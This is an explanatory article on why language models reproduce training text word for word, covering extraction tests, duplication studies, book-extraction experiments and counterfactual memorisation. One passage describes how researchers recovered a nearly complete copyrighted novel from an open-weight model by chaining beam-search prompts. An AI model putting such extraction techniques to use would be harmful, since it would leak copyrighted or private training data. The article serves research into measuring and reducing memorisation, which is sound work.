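# Why language models reproduce text word for word, and whether this shows understanding

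## What word-for-word reproduction is and how it is measured

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers build one by adjusting an enormous set of numbers until the program predicts well how passages in a huge collection of writing continue. Most of what the finished program writes matches no existing document, but some does. A model given the opening of a famous novel may continue with the novel's next sentences, and a model told to repeat a paragraph will usually return it unchanged.

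Computer scientists first studied the copying of training text mainly as a privacy problem. The issue reached a wider public in December 2023, when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes a 127-page exhibit in the case, which showed OpenAI's GPT-4 reproducing large parts of *Times* articles when given their opening sentences. Copying is also part of a dispute about whether language models understand anything. Some people take it as evidence of memory without understanding, others think it is compatible with understanding, and others think it doesn't settle the question. All three views depend on assumptions about what a model does when it copies and how often it copies.

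### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given any stretch of text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) give the example of a model trained on fairy tales, which will probably assign the highest probability to "time" after "once upon a". The next token can also be harder to predict. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) give the example of "The dog barked at the", after which a model may rate "cat" above "chair" or "moon" without any token being close to certain.

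These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of its network influence one another. During training, a program runs passages through the network, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights so that this token would have received a slightly higher probability. Over billions or trillions of tokens, these adjustments mostly encode general regularities, such as grammar or what dogs tend to bark at. They can also encode a particular passage, because a prediction improves the training score equally whether it rests on a rule of grammar or on that exact passage. The weights stay fixed after training. They hold no separate file for each text, and Lemley and Cooper point out that even the people who build models typically do not know where in the weights a given piece of information is stored.

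To turn probabilities into text, a second procedure picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the likeliest token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time, apart from small hardware differences. Sampling instead draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. After "Harry" it might pick "Potter" on most runs and "Truman" on a few. Researchers often restrict the draw to the 40 likeliest tokens to rule out very unlikely ones. The model's weights do not change between runs, so all the variation comes from the draw.

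### Exact recall, prompt copying and memorisation

A model can reproduce a source word for word in two different ways, exact recall and prompt copying. In exact recall, the text comes from the model's weights. According to the Stanford AI Lab, most models with around seven billion weights, when given the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* up to "perfectly normal,", continue with "thank you very much". The prompt doesn't contain those words, so they must come from the weights. In prompt copying, the model repeats text that is already in the prompt, such as a sentence the user has asked it to repeat, and doesn't need to have learned it in training. Prompt copying has its own mechanisms, including components called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and make whatever followed it more likely to come next.

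In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave the chat model OLMo 2 32B Instruct the prompt "Repeat after me", followed by 3,000 passages from its likely training data and 3,000 comparable passages from outside it. The model repeated both sets at the same rate. A researcher who tested only the first set could have mistaken copying from the prompt for memory of the training data.

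For text that comes from the weights, Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish three terms that people often confuse. A model has *memorised* a piece of training data when someone can recover from the model, by any means, an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that data. *Regurgitation* happens when the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user wanted one. *Extraction* happens when a user deliberately prompts the model for such a copy and gets it. Memorisation is therefore a property of the weights that arises in training, while regurgitation and extraction are symptoms of it that appear when the model is used.

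In terms of probability, a model has memorised a passage if training on it has led the model to give it unusually high probability. Lemley and Cooper compare this to a loaded die that comes up three 95% of the time. A memorised passage may still be hard to extract, so a failed attempt is weak evidence that the model never memorised it.

The passages that models reproduce also differ in kind. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts the passages reproduced by Pythia, a family of models. Pythia's training data is public, so the researchers could look up how often each passage occurred in it.

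In one classification, *recitation* is the word-for-word reproduction of a passage that has at least six duplicates in the training collection. Typical examples are software licences, Bible verses and the boilerplate of web pages. The cut-off has some basis in evidence. For rare passages, how predictable the text is to the model is a good guide to whether the model has memorised it, but this stops being true at about six duplicates.

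*Reconstruction* covers passages that follow a pattern with one logical continuation. Prashanth and colleagues used two patterns, short repeating sequences ("Go Go Go") and counting sequences such as "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3". A model that has picked up the pattern can finish such a passage perfectly without ever having met it, so reconstruction may involve no memorisation of the passage at all. (Cooper and Grimmelmann use the same word for recovering training data by any means. Here it always has the narrower sense.)

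The remaining category, *recollection*, is the reproduction of text that is neither heavily duplicated nor built on one of the two patterns. It is the most puzzling category because these passages appeared only a few times in the training data. It is also the least tidy, because much of the recollected code followed templates that the two rules do not cover, and much of the recollected prose was legal or liturgical text, which exists in many slightly different versions. Some recollection is therefore probably closely related to the other two categories.

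### The extraction test

Researchers infer memorisation from a model's output, because nobody can yet read a memorised passage directly off the weights. In the standard test, they take 100 consecutive tokens of training text, give the model the first 50, and let it continue by greedy decoding. They then check whether its next 50 tokens match the original exactly. The test works better on models that simply continue text than on chatbots, which tend to answer instead. Prashanth and colleagues used a shorter version, giving the model 32 tokens and checking the next 32. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (October 2026) still describes this kind of test as the common measure.

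The length of the continuation matters because a capable model can guess a short one without having memorised it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues measured how often this happens by testing the base version of OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training period and 5,000 from entries dated after its training data ended, which it should not have seen. When they checked only ten tokens, the model completed 7.54% of the older passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction was guessing. When they checked 50 tokens, it completed 0.74% of the older passages and only one of the newer ones, which turned out to have been in the training data.

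Fifty tokens is a convention, though, and a model can still reproduce very predictable text of that length without having memorized it. The Stanford AI Lab describes a Pythia model that completed a list of medical abbreviations found only once in its training data. An earlier version of the model, saved before training reached that list, completed it too.

A greedy test gives only a yes or a no. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, proposed measuring instead how likely the passage is to appear when the model samples. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

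p(passage) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token 50)

Because the token probabilities are multiplied, a slightly lower probability for each token makes the whole passage much less likely. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.99, it produces the full 50-token passage about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 0.9 per token, this falls to about one run in 200. At 0.5 per token, which would be a confident guess in most ordinary prose, it is less than one in a quadrillion. A model therefore has an appreciable chance of reproducing a passage of this length only if it gives almost every correct token a probability close to 1.

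The two ways of testing can disagree in either direction. If the model gives each token in a passage a probability of 0.9, a greedy test succeeds every time because no other token can be more likely, even though a user who samples would rarely see the passage. If just one token in the passage is the model's close second choice, the greedy test fails, although sampling might produce the passage fairly often. The probabilistic measure also takes little compute, because researchers run the full 100 tokens through the model once and multiply the probabilities it gave to the actual tokens, without generating anything.

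### Why near matches count

A single comma can make either version of the test miss a reproduced passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues illustrate this in *How much more extraction risk do we find* with a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 1 13B, a model from Meta. When given the words about Tom and Daisy being "careless people", the model, using greedy decoding, matches the book until the end of the extract, where it puts an ellipsis instead of a full stop. The standard test does not count the passage as reproduced, although a reader would.

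Researchers account for this by allowing a small edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the original. For the *Gatsby* passage, the exact text has a probability of 14.3%, the version with the ellipsis 14.8%, and a third version, two edits away, 6.7%. Counting all three raises the probability of reproduction to at least 35.8%, two and a half times the probability of an exact match.

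Adding up the probabilities of all near matches is hard because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two places. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches only among the likeliest continuations and adds up the probabilities of those close enough to the original. The result is a minimum because the search can miss near matches but never includes false ones. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, the share of passages that passed rose from 1.42% with exact matching to 2.57% with near matches included, so exact matching had missed over two fifths of them.

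### Two hundred books

Average rates like these are low, but they can hide much higher rates for individual works. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of individual works, tested 200 books on 14 models in more than 3,000 experiments. The method requires the model's own probabilities, so the study used open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Researchers have also obtained long passages of books from commercial models. All the books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several of the models had certainly trained on. The team drew 100 books at random and hand-picked the other 100, which included popular titles, obscure ones, and works by authors who were suing Meta. Because of this selection, the results are weak evidence of how much of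 the average book a model memorises, and the models all date from 2024 or earlier.

The researchers used the usual test, which gives the model 50 tokens and checks the next 50, but they started a new passage every ten characters through each book. *The Great Gatsby* alone gave about 27,000 overlapping passages. They counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing the 50 checked tokens exactly when sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step. That works out at about 87% per token. Their summary figure, coverage, is the share of a book's characters that fall inside at least one extracted passage.

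To check that these results were not due to chance, the researchers ran the same procedure where the model could not have memorised the book. One check used Phi 4, a model that Microsoft had not trained on whole copyrighted books. Another used four books published in 2025, after the Llama models had finished training. The only passages that passed the threshold were copyright notices and famous quotations, which could have appeared elsewhere in the training data. In one of the 2025 novels, the most likely passage of the author's own prose had a probability about 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold.

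Given that margin, the 0.1% threshold is cautious, and the follow-up by Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues shows that it misses some memorised text. They set a separate threshold for each book, equal to the highest probability the model gave to any passage from a later book by the same author. By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book could be obtained word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. Some of the remaining passages were so improbable that producing one by sampling would take longer than the age of the universe. They would reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that is both memorised by their standard and practical to extract.

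Most models had memorised little or nothing of most of the 200 books, but some had memorised large parts of others. For *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, coverage stayed below 0.4% on every model. On Llama 3.1 70B, it was about 12.5% for Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, 49.1% for Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* and 96.3% for the first *Harry Potter* book. The same model had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. Coverage also depends on the length of the prompt. For *Beloved*, it rose to nearly 80% with 800 tokens of context instead of 50.

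Models of similar size also differed on the same book. DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B covered 3.9% and 5.8% of *The Alchemist*, against Llama's 49.1%. This comparison is hard to interpret because nobody outside the two companies knows whether their training data included Books3. Three models that were all trained on Books3 allow a cleaner comparison. At a stricter threshold of 1%, coverage of *Harry Potter* was 0.4% for Pythia 12B, 25.5% for Llama 1 65B and 90.9% for Llama 3.1 70B. Training on a book is therefore not enough for a model to memorise it. Size and training choices matter, and so, very probably, does the number of copies and quotations of a popular book in the training data.

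High coverage means that someone can recover a book in pieces if they already have half of it to use as prompts. For *Harry Potter*, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the six tokens "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search, a method that keeps several candidate continuations and selects the most probable. They then fed the output back in as the next prompt. After the first few thousand tokens, the prompts contained only text the model had generated, except for chapter headings, which the code supplied because the model tended to stop at the ends of chapters. This produced a nearly complete copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in formatting and in American spelling.

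The same procedure did not work on *Sandman Slim*. Lemley and Cooper report that, given the first few sentences, the model wrote a plausible story of its own instead of Kadrey's text. But the story used the hero's name, James Stark, and his nickname, neither of which was in the prompt, so the model had retained some details of the book.

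## Repeated exposure as the cause

Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce the first *Harry Potter* book but not *Sandman Slim*. The simplest explanation is that the text of *Harry Potter* appeared far more often in its training data, since copies of the book and quotations from it are presumably far more common online. On this account, each additional copy slightly raises the probability the model gives to the continuation of a passage, until almost every token in it has a probability close to 1.

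Training collections contain a lot of repeated text, even after their compilers have tried to remove it. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, searched four collections for duplicates. In C4, a large collection of web pages, they found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times. In RealNews, a collection of news articles, 19.4% of the tokens were part of a stretch of at least 50 tokens that also occurred elsewhere. Some of this repetition comes from news sites that run the same article. Much of it is computer-generated text, such as adverts for flights that differ only in the places and dates.

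### How repetition strengthens a continuation

When a standard software licence comes up in training, the training program scores each of the model's predictions with a penalty called the loss. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct token, so it is zero if p is 1 and grows as p falls. The program then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Each adjustment is based on a whole batch of passages (1,024 sequences in Pythia's case), so one licence contributes only a small part of it.

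A second copy of the licence has the same opening and continuation, so it pushes the weights in much the same direction as the first, and the two adjustments add up. Most openings, such as "The dog barked at the", are followed by different words in different texts, so the adjustments partly cancel and leave the probability spread over several words. The loss is lowest when the model gives each continuation a probability equal to the share of cases in which it followed that opening. In the middle of a standard licence, that share is close to 100% for the licence's next word, so training pushes the model towards the exact text.

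The push toward the correct token weakens as the model's predictions improve. It is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so it is fifty times stronger when p is 0.5 than when p is 0.99. Once the model predicts the licence well, further copies mostly restore what training on other text has undone.

Small increases in each token's probability also multiply over a passage. If repetition raises each one by about a third, a 25-token passage becomes roughly 1,000 times more likely (1.32²⁵).

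### Early findings on duplication, size and prompt length

Some of the first measurements found a difference of about that size. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) had models with up to 1.5 billion weights generate text without a prompt, and counted how often each 100-character sequence from the training data appeared in the output. A sequence that occurred ten times in the data was generated about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. If the models had generated sequences in proportion to their frequency in the data, the ratio would have been ten. Even so, the models generated repeated sequences less often than the data contained them.

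Counts like these can't rule out that the texts people copy are also easier to learn. A better test is to remove the duplicates. Lee and colleagues trained one model with 1.5 billion weights on C4 and another on C4 without its duplicates. Over 1% of the tokens the first model produced without a prompt belonged to a memorised passage. The second model's rate was a tenth of that, and it was no worse at predicting other text. Kandpal and colleagues compared the same kind of model pair and found that removing duplicates cut the number of copied 400-character sequences in the output twentyfold.

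Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, extended the measurements to model size and prompt length. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on a public text collection called the Pile, on roughly 500,000 passages from that collection. They sampled passages with hundreds of copies as heavily as those with only a few, and gave the models all but the last 50 tokens of each passage. Each doubling in the number of copies raised the share of passages completed exactly by about the same number of percentage points. A tenfold increase in model size raised it by 19 percentage points. The largest model, with six billion weights, completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of prompt and 65% when given 450.

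These percentages are high because the sample was full of duplicated text, so only the trends matter. To check that the larger models were not just better at guessing, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2, a model trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of the passages GPT-2 completed were number sequences, stock phrases and similar text.

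Unlike the other two factors, prompt length does not change the model's weights. A longer prompt distinguishes the memorised passage from others that begin similarly, so the model reproduces text that it would not reproduce from a shorter prompt.

The effect of size also appears in newer models. OLMo 3 comes in versions with 7 and 32 billion weights, trained on identical data. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) measured how much code each version had memorised by comparing a model trained on a text with a counterfactual model trained the same way without it. The smaller version had memorised up to 50% less by this measure.

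### Pairs of texts that occur together

If repetition links an opening to its continuation, it should also link any two texts that regularly appear one after the other. Web pages with a well-known riddle usually give the answer below it, and a program that predicts the next token treats the answer as more of the same passage. The same applies to a title and the text under it, or a famous sentence and its usual translation.

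The effect of repeated exposure is clearest when someone changes a well-known riddle or puzzle. The altered version shares most of its words with the original, so the weights still favour the old answer. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 variations of them. The models solved the originals almost perfectly, but they often gave the familiar solution to variations it no longer fitted. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a similar experiment, in which even models that write out their reasoning before answering gave the original solution about a fifth of the time.

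*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared genuine riddles with look-alikes that were probably not in any training data. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the look-alikes. Given the first 40% of each riddle, some models could complete up to 43% of the set almost word for word. Models that recalled more riddles also answered more of them correctly (a rank correlation of 0.88). This is weak evidence that recall causes correct answers, because there were only nine models and a stronger model might both remember more and reason better.

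Researchers outside AI companies usually can't count the copies of a book in the training data, so they use its popularity as a stand-in. *Copyright Violations and Large Language Models* (2023) found that models reproduced longer stretches of books with more editions and more reviews on Goodreads. *Memorization* (2025) tested a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 on 32 books and found a correlation of 0.5 between a book's number of ratings and how closely the model could reconstruct it. *The Communist Manifesto* scored 0.95 out of 1 for word overlap, and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* scored 0.91. Popularity made no difference for books published after the model's training data ended, which suggests the correlation comes from training.

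Models can also identify some books from their text. *OWL* (2025) tested whether models could name the book a passage came from and fill in missing character names. They did well on famous titles such as *Of Mice and Men*, but scored close to zero on less prominent works and on translations unlikely to be in their training data.

The translation experiments come closest to isolating the effect of seeing a text paired with its translation. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) trained models with one and eight billion weights on data with inserted sentences from a translation test. It scored their translations by BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how far a translation shares word sequences with a reference translation. The larger model scored 31.0 from English to German without any insertions, 31.6 after training on the English sentences alone, and 33.1 after training on the German ones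 alone. It scored 40.6 after training on each English sentence together with its translation, so most of the gain came from pairing the two texts.

Other translation work suggests that a model can draw on a memorised translation even when the input doesn't exactly match the source sentence it was trained on. According to *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026), a memorised sentence in the target language can raise a model's scores when it translates from many different source languages. Earlier researchers had found translation models that produced a stored translation after reading only part of the source sentence. Such pairs are easy to spot in small collections. In the data for *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026), the German sentence "Werde gekocht" ("be cooked") occurs 87 times as the translation of lines from different papyri. The models scored 29 to 47 BLEU points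 higher on test items whose German translation also appeared in training.

### Hubble and the size of the collection

Popular texts differ from obscure ones in more than their number of copies, so the studies of books leave room for doubt about whether repetition is the cause. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) addressed this by controlling how often each text appeared in the training data. They trained matched pairs of models with one or eight billion weights on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair was trained on the ordinary collection, and the other on the same collection with book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts inserted. The team randomly chose whether to insert each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They first removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the insertions, so that the counts would be accurate. The inserted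 text made up 0.08% of the smaller collection.

Because the number of copies of each text was random, differences in recall between texts with many and few copies must come from the copies. Recall rose with repetition, sometimes quickly. After 16 copies of an invented biography, the eight-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could supply a missing detail with close to 100% accuracy when given the rest of the biography. On three sets of test questions, even one copy raised its accuracy. How early the effect appears depends on the measure. For Wikipedia passages, the model's loss was detectably lower after four copies, but a test of exact reproduction showed no effect until 16.

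The main finding was that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the training collection, not just on the number of copies. Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less on nearly every task than those trained on 100 billion, even though both training sets contained the same insertions, repeated the same number of times.

A simple calculation shows why this might be. Suppose each copy adds one unit of strength to a memory, and the training between one copy and the next removes half of that strength. The strength never rises above two units, however many copies the model trains on. If the copies come closer together and only a tenth is lost in between, the strength can approach ten units. The real process is surely less regular, but it also combines strengthening from each copy with forgetting between copies.

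Six further models with one billion weights showed the forgetting directly. When the text was inserted only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised it. Inserting it only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than inserting it throughout. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), a survey from earlier the same year, had listed the effect of training data order as an open question.

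Hubble also tested the effect of popularity by inserting into the training data passages from popular and unpopular books in Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright texts. The researchers expected models to memorise the popular books better because the rest of the training data would discuss them more. With the number of copies held equal, the smaller model showed no noticeable difference and the larger model showed only a slight one. This is what one would expect if fame helps a model memorise a book mainly by increasing the number of copies in the training data.

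Some of what the models gained from exact copies depended on the form of the text. The researchers inserted some WinoGrande questions into the training data in a multiple-choice format, then tested them as fill-in-the-blank sentences. The more copies the model had trained on, the worse it did. For biographies repeated many times, the eight-billion-parameter model trained on varied paraphrases was better at answering from a person's name alone than the one trained on identical copies. Repeating exact wording seems to help a model recite a text more than it helps the model use the content in other settings.

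### What one exposure leaves behind

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, measured how much a model retains after a single exposure. They continued training partly trained Pythia models in two versions, one on the original data and the other on the same data with new passages inserted, so that any difference between the two came from those passages. The 100 passages, each 256 tokens long, came from web pages and other texts published after the Pile was compiled. The researchers also made a second set by shuffling the tokens of each passage into random order.

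In the single-exposure test, each model was trained on a batch containing the passage, then for 200 more steps. Regular checks measured the longest run of tokens that the model could correctly produce when prompted with some part of the passage. At a batch size of 128, the model with 6.9 billion weights peaked at about 12 tokens (± 3.7), about 25 to 100 steps after training on the passage. For shuffled passages, the peak was about five tokens.

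Twelve tokens is a long clause or a short sentence, well below the 32 or 50 tokens that researchers usually require to count text as memorised. Even twelve is probably an overestimate, because the recalled run got shorter as the batch got larger, and Pythia's original training used batches eight times the size. The experiment also used larger weight adjustments than the original training made at that stage, to give memorisation a better chance. The experimenters conclude that a Pythia-sized model is extremely unlikely to memorise an arbitrary passage after seeing it once.

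The passages that Pythia memorised in its original training fit this conclusion. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, 94% of a sample of memorised sequences occurred at least once per five million training examples, or roughly 20 times or more in the full collection of about 98 million. Most of the others seemed to have been learned from one exposure but were not.

A further experiment showed that recall depends on more than repetition. The researchers took versions of smaller Pythia models saved after 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 training steps, and trained each version of a model on the same passages the same number of times. The later versions recalled longer runs of text. The larger of the two models also recalled more than the smaller one, despite being trained on the passages 20 times rather than 40. Later versions were also better at recalling shuffled text, although in all but one case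 they recalled less of it than of the normal passages. How much a model memorizes from each copy therefore depends on what it has already learned. This may help explain why Hubble models recalled passages inserted late in training so well, along with the shorter time left for forgetting.

### Why common text needs repetition and some rare text does not

Researchers had long suspected that later training overwrites what a model learned earlier. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, tried to observe this happening. They broke down the effect of a single adjustment of the weights on the loss for a given passage into three factors:

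change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of adjustment × alignment)

Sensitivity is how strongly the loss on the passage reacts to changes in the weights. Alignment is how closely the adjustment matches the direction that would lower that loss, on a scale from −1 to 1. An adjustment with positive alignment makes the passage more probable, one with negative alignment makes it less probable, and one with zero alignment changes the model without affecting the passage.

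The study covered Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion weights and focused on the one with 1 billion. For each model, the researchers picked 32 recited passages, which occur more than five times in the training data, and 32 recollected ones, which occur five times or fewer. As controls, they used equally common and equally rare passages that the finished model does not reproduce. They added the passages to a batch at each saved stage of training and calculated the adjustment that would result, without looking up when each passage had actually appeared in training.

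Memorised passages were well aligned with the adjustments they caused. The alignment was between 0.3 and 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for the controls. Training on a copy of a recited passage is therefore unusually effective at making that passage more probable.

From about step 256 until the end of training, adjustments from other text worked increasingly against the recited passages, mostly in the lowest layers of the network. Without fresh copies, the model would have gradually lost these passages. For recollected passages, the alignment with adjustments from other text stayed around zero, so the model kept what it had learned about them without needing fresh copies. Other text interfered less with recited passages in larger models, which would help to explain why those models memorise more.

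This explains well why common passages need their repeated copies, but it explains less about rare ones. The unmemorised control passages also showed about zero erosion, so a lack of erosion can't explain why a model memorises some rare texts and not others. The recollected group also reflects a selection effect, because a rare passage that other training had overwritten would no longer be reproducible at the end and so could not have been included.

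Recall also appeared surprisingly early. The loss on recited passages fell below that of the controls after 256 steps, and the loss on recollected passages did so after 1,000, which is less than 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model's top choice was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in memorised passages, almost double the share for the controls. Its score on a test of basic English grammar reached a first plateau at about the same point, so exact recall emerged before general competence had fully developed. A simple classifier using only measurements from step 10,000 predicted with 90.6% accuracy which passages the finished model would reproduce.

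Repetition does not easily explain this timing for rare passages. A text that occurs at most five times has less than a 5% chance of appearing in the first 1% of training. Most of the recollected passages must therefore have been easier to predict than the controls before the model had trained on them, either because they were predictable in themselves or because close variants had already appeared.

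Eichin and colleagues also tested their analysis by changing the weights. They ranked the billion-weight model's weights by how much they had contributed to learning the memorised passages, and set the top ones to zero. When the ranking used measurements up to step 2,000, zeroing one weight in 5,000 ended almost all exact recall of these passages in the finished model. With measurements from later in training, zeroing one in 50,000 was enough, and the loss on the control passages rose by less than 0.1.

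In models of up to a billion weights, switching off a single attention head, a component that passes information from one token to another, had nearly the same effect. The billion-weight model could then reproduce only six of the 64 memorised passages, and its loss on the controls rose by about 0.25. Using the same search, the researchers found no such head in models of 1.4 billion weights or more, and they did not establish how their interventions affected the models' other abilities.

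### Texts that repetition does not explain

The controlled experiments all used small open models, because the experiments require the complete training data and, for some tests, copies of the model saved during training. The largest model in Hubble has eight billion weights, and the largest in the other two studies has 6.9 billion. Commercial models are larger, so they should need fewer copies of a passage to reproduce it, but they also train on far more text, which should raise the number needed. Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as Hubble's larger collection. Nobody outside the companies can say which effect is larger in their models.

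Studies that trace output back to complete training collections support the repetition account for most of what models reproduce. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) traced the output of OLMo 3 32B and two smaller models. When OLMo 3 started from an empty prompt, 41.4% of its outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from its training data. Its longest matches were mostly coding exercises and other code, while the smaller models mostly reproduced licences, templates and formulaic newspaper notices. The openings of such long matches typically occurred many times in the training data, with median counts between 18 and 71 for OLMo 3.

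But some long matches occurred only once. When Comma, a model with seven billion weights trained on openly licensed text, was given an empty prompt, 6.6% of its outputs contained a 50-token passage that appeared only once in the whole collection. Some of these passages may have had near-copies that were not counted, because an exact search misses copies that differ by a comma or a date. *Merlin* (2026) reports that Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye estimated that a near-copy contributes about 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy.

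Phrases shared between texts can also contribute to memorisation. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) examined fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model to a task. Passages that a Pythia model memorised during fine-tuning shared many more eight-token phrases with the rest of the fine-tuning data than did similar passages that it did not memorise. A model may therefore see many parts of a text repeatedly even if the whole text occurs only once.

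Even where researchers can count repetitions properly, frequency only roughly predicts how faithfully a model will reproduce a particular text. *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (2026) describes a model trained to write the title of the article a reader will open next. The correlation between how often a title was the target in training and how faithfully the model reproduced it was about 0.30, which leaves roughly 90% of the variation unexplained. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) calls repetition "one of the clearest predictors of memorization", but adds that particular cases are hard to attribute to repetition, partly because some text was predictable to begin with.

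A counterfactual comparison of OLMo 3 gives an idea of how often a model can reproduce text without training on that particular copy. After training on a collection of Python functions, the 32-billion-parameter model completed 1.6% of them almost word for word. A reference model that had not trained on the collection completed 1.2%. Its training data may have included nearly identical code from elsewhere, or the functions may have been easy to guess.

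## Statistical likelihood as the cause

Some of the text that models reproduce may be easy to predict. Anyone who sees a column of numbers running from 265 to 268 will write 269 next, and the result will match any document that contains the same column, even though nothing was copied.

The extraction test cannot rule out statistical likelihood as the cause, because training collections contain many forms, tables, lists and code in which the next token is almost always easy to predict. Any good predictor will therefore reproduce some of them exactly, and a better predictor will reproduce more. This could partly explain why larger models pass the test more often, though it explained only a small part of the difference in Carlini and colleagues' sample of heavily duplicated text.

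The claim that such output needs no stored copy has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that the model did not need to train on this particular document, because it had trained on many others like it. The stronger version is that the wording did not need to appear anywhere in the training data. The evidence for the weaker version is much better.

### Texts that a good predictor can finish

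Huang and colleagues examined the passages that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model reproduced even though they were rare in its training data. These passages seemed to show that the model could memorise a text from one exposure. The researchers sorted them by hand into four kinds.

| Kind of text | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Template whose variable details are usually in the prompt | 54% | Java code that reads and sets a named variable |
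| Variant of another text, differing in spacing, punctuation or wording | 21% | Two verses of Psalm 91 |
| Inductive pattern, such as an ordered or repeating sequence | 17% | A table in which each number is one higher than in the row above |
| Composition of frequent phrases | 8% | A list of liver enzymes with their abbreviations and older names |

Some of these passages had many near-copies that an exact search had missed. The model could already produce others, at least in a very similar form, before it was trained on them.

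The number tables are the clearest case for the stronger claim. They are what Prashanth and colleagues call reconstruction, and a model that can count can continue them from the prompt alone.

Boilerplate code is nearly as clear an example. Java programmers conventionally write one short function that returns a variable and another that changes it, and they name both functions after the variable. Once the prompt contains the variable's name, the convention determines almost all the code that follows. The model must have learned the convention from other programs, but its training data needn't have included this variable.

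Licences are different because a model can only have learned their wording from copies. No rule of English leads to "you may not use this file except in compliance with the License". The model doesn't need the copy in any particular file, because thousands of other files contain the same words. The same is true of the Psalm and of the fixed wording in many templates. Of the four kinds in the table, only the inductive patterns, 17% of the total, clearly require no memory of the wording.

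### Comparing models with and without a text

A counterfactual comparison separates what a model owes to a particular document from what it would have predicted anyway. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the memorisation of a text x as a difference between two averages:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S]

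Here S is a random sample of the training collection, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M measures how well that model predicts x. E is the average over samples and training runs. The first term is the average score of models trained on x, and the second is the average score of models trained without it.

The following example uses invented numbers. M is the probability that the model produces the text's 50-token continuation exactly.

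| Text (invented figures) | Trained with it | Trained without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting sequence | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Paragraph from a novel, repeated often | 0.60 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.60 |
| One copy of a common licence | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Paragraph from a blog, seen once | about 10⁻¹³ | about 10⁻¹⁵ | almost 0 |

The counting sequence is equally likely with or without training on it, because each token follows from the last. The novel's paragraph is likely only after training on it. In the novel's row, "without it" means that all copies of the paragraph were removed from the training data. A probability of 10⁻¹⁵ corresponds to about 0.5 for each token.

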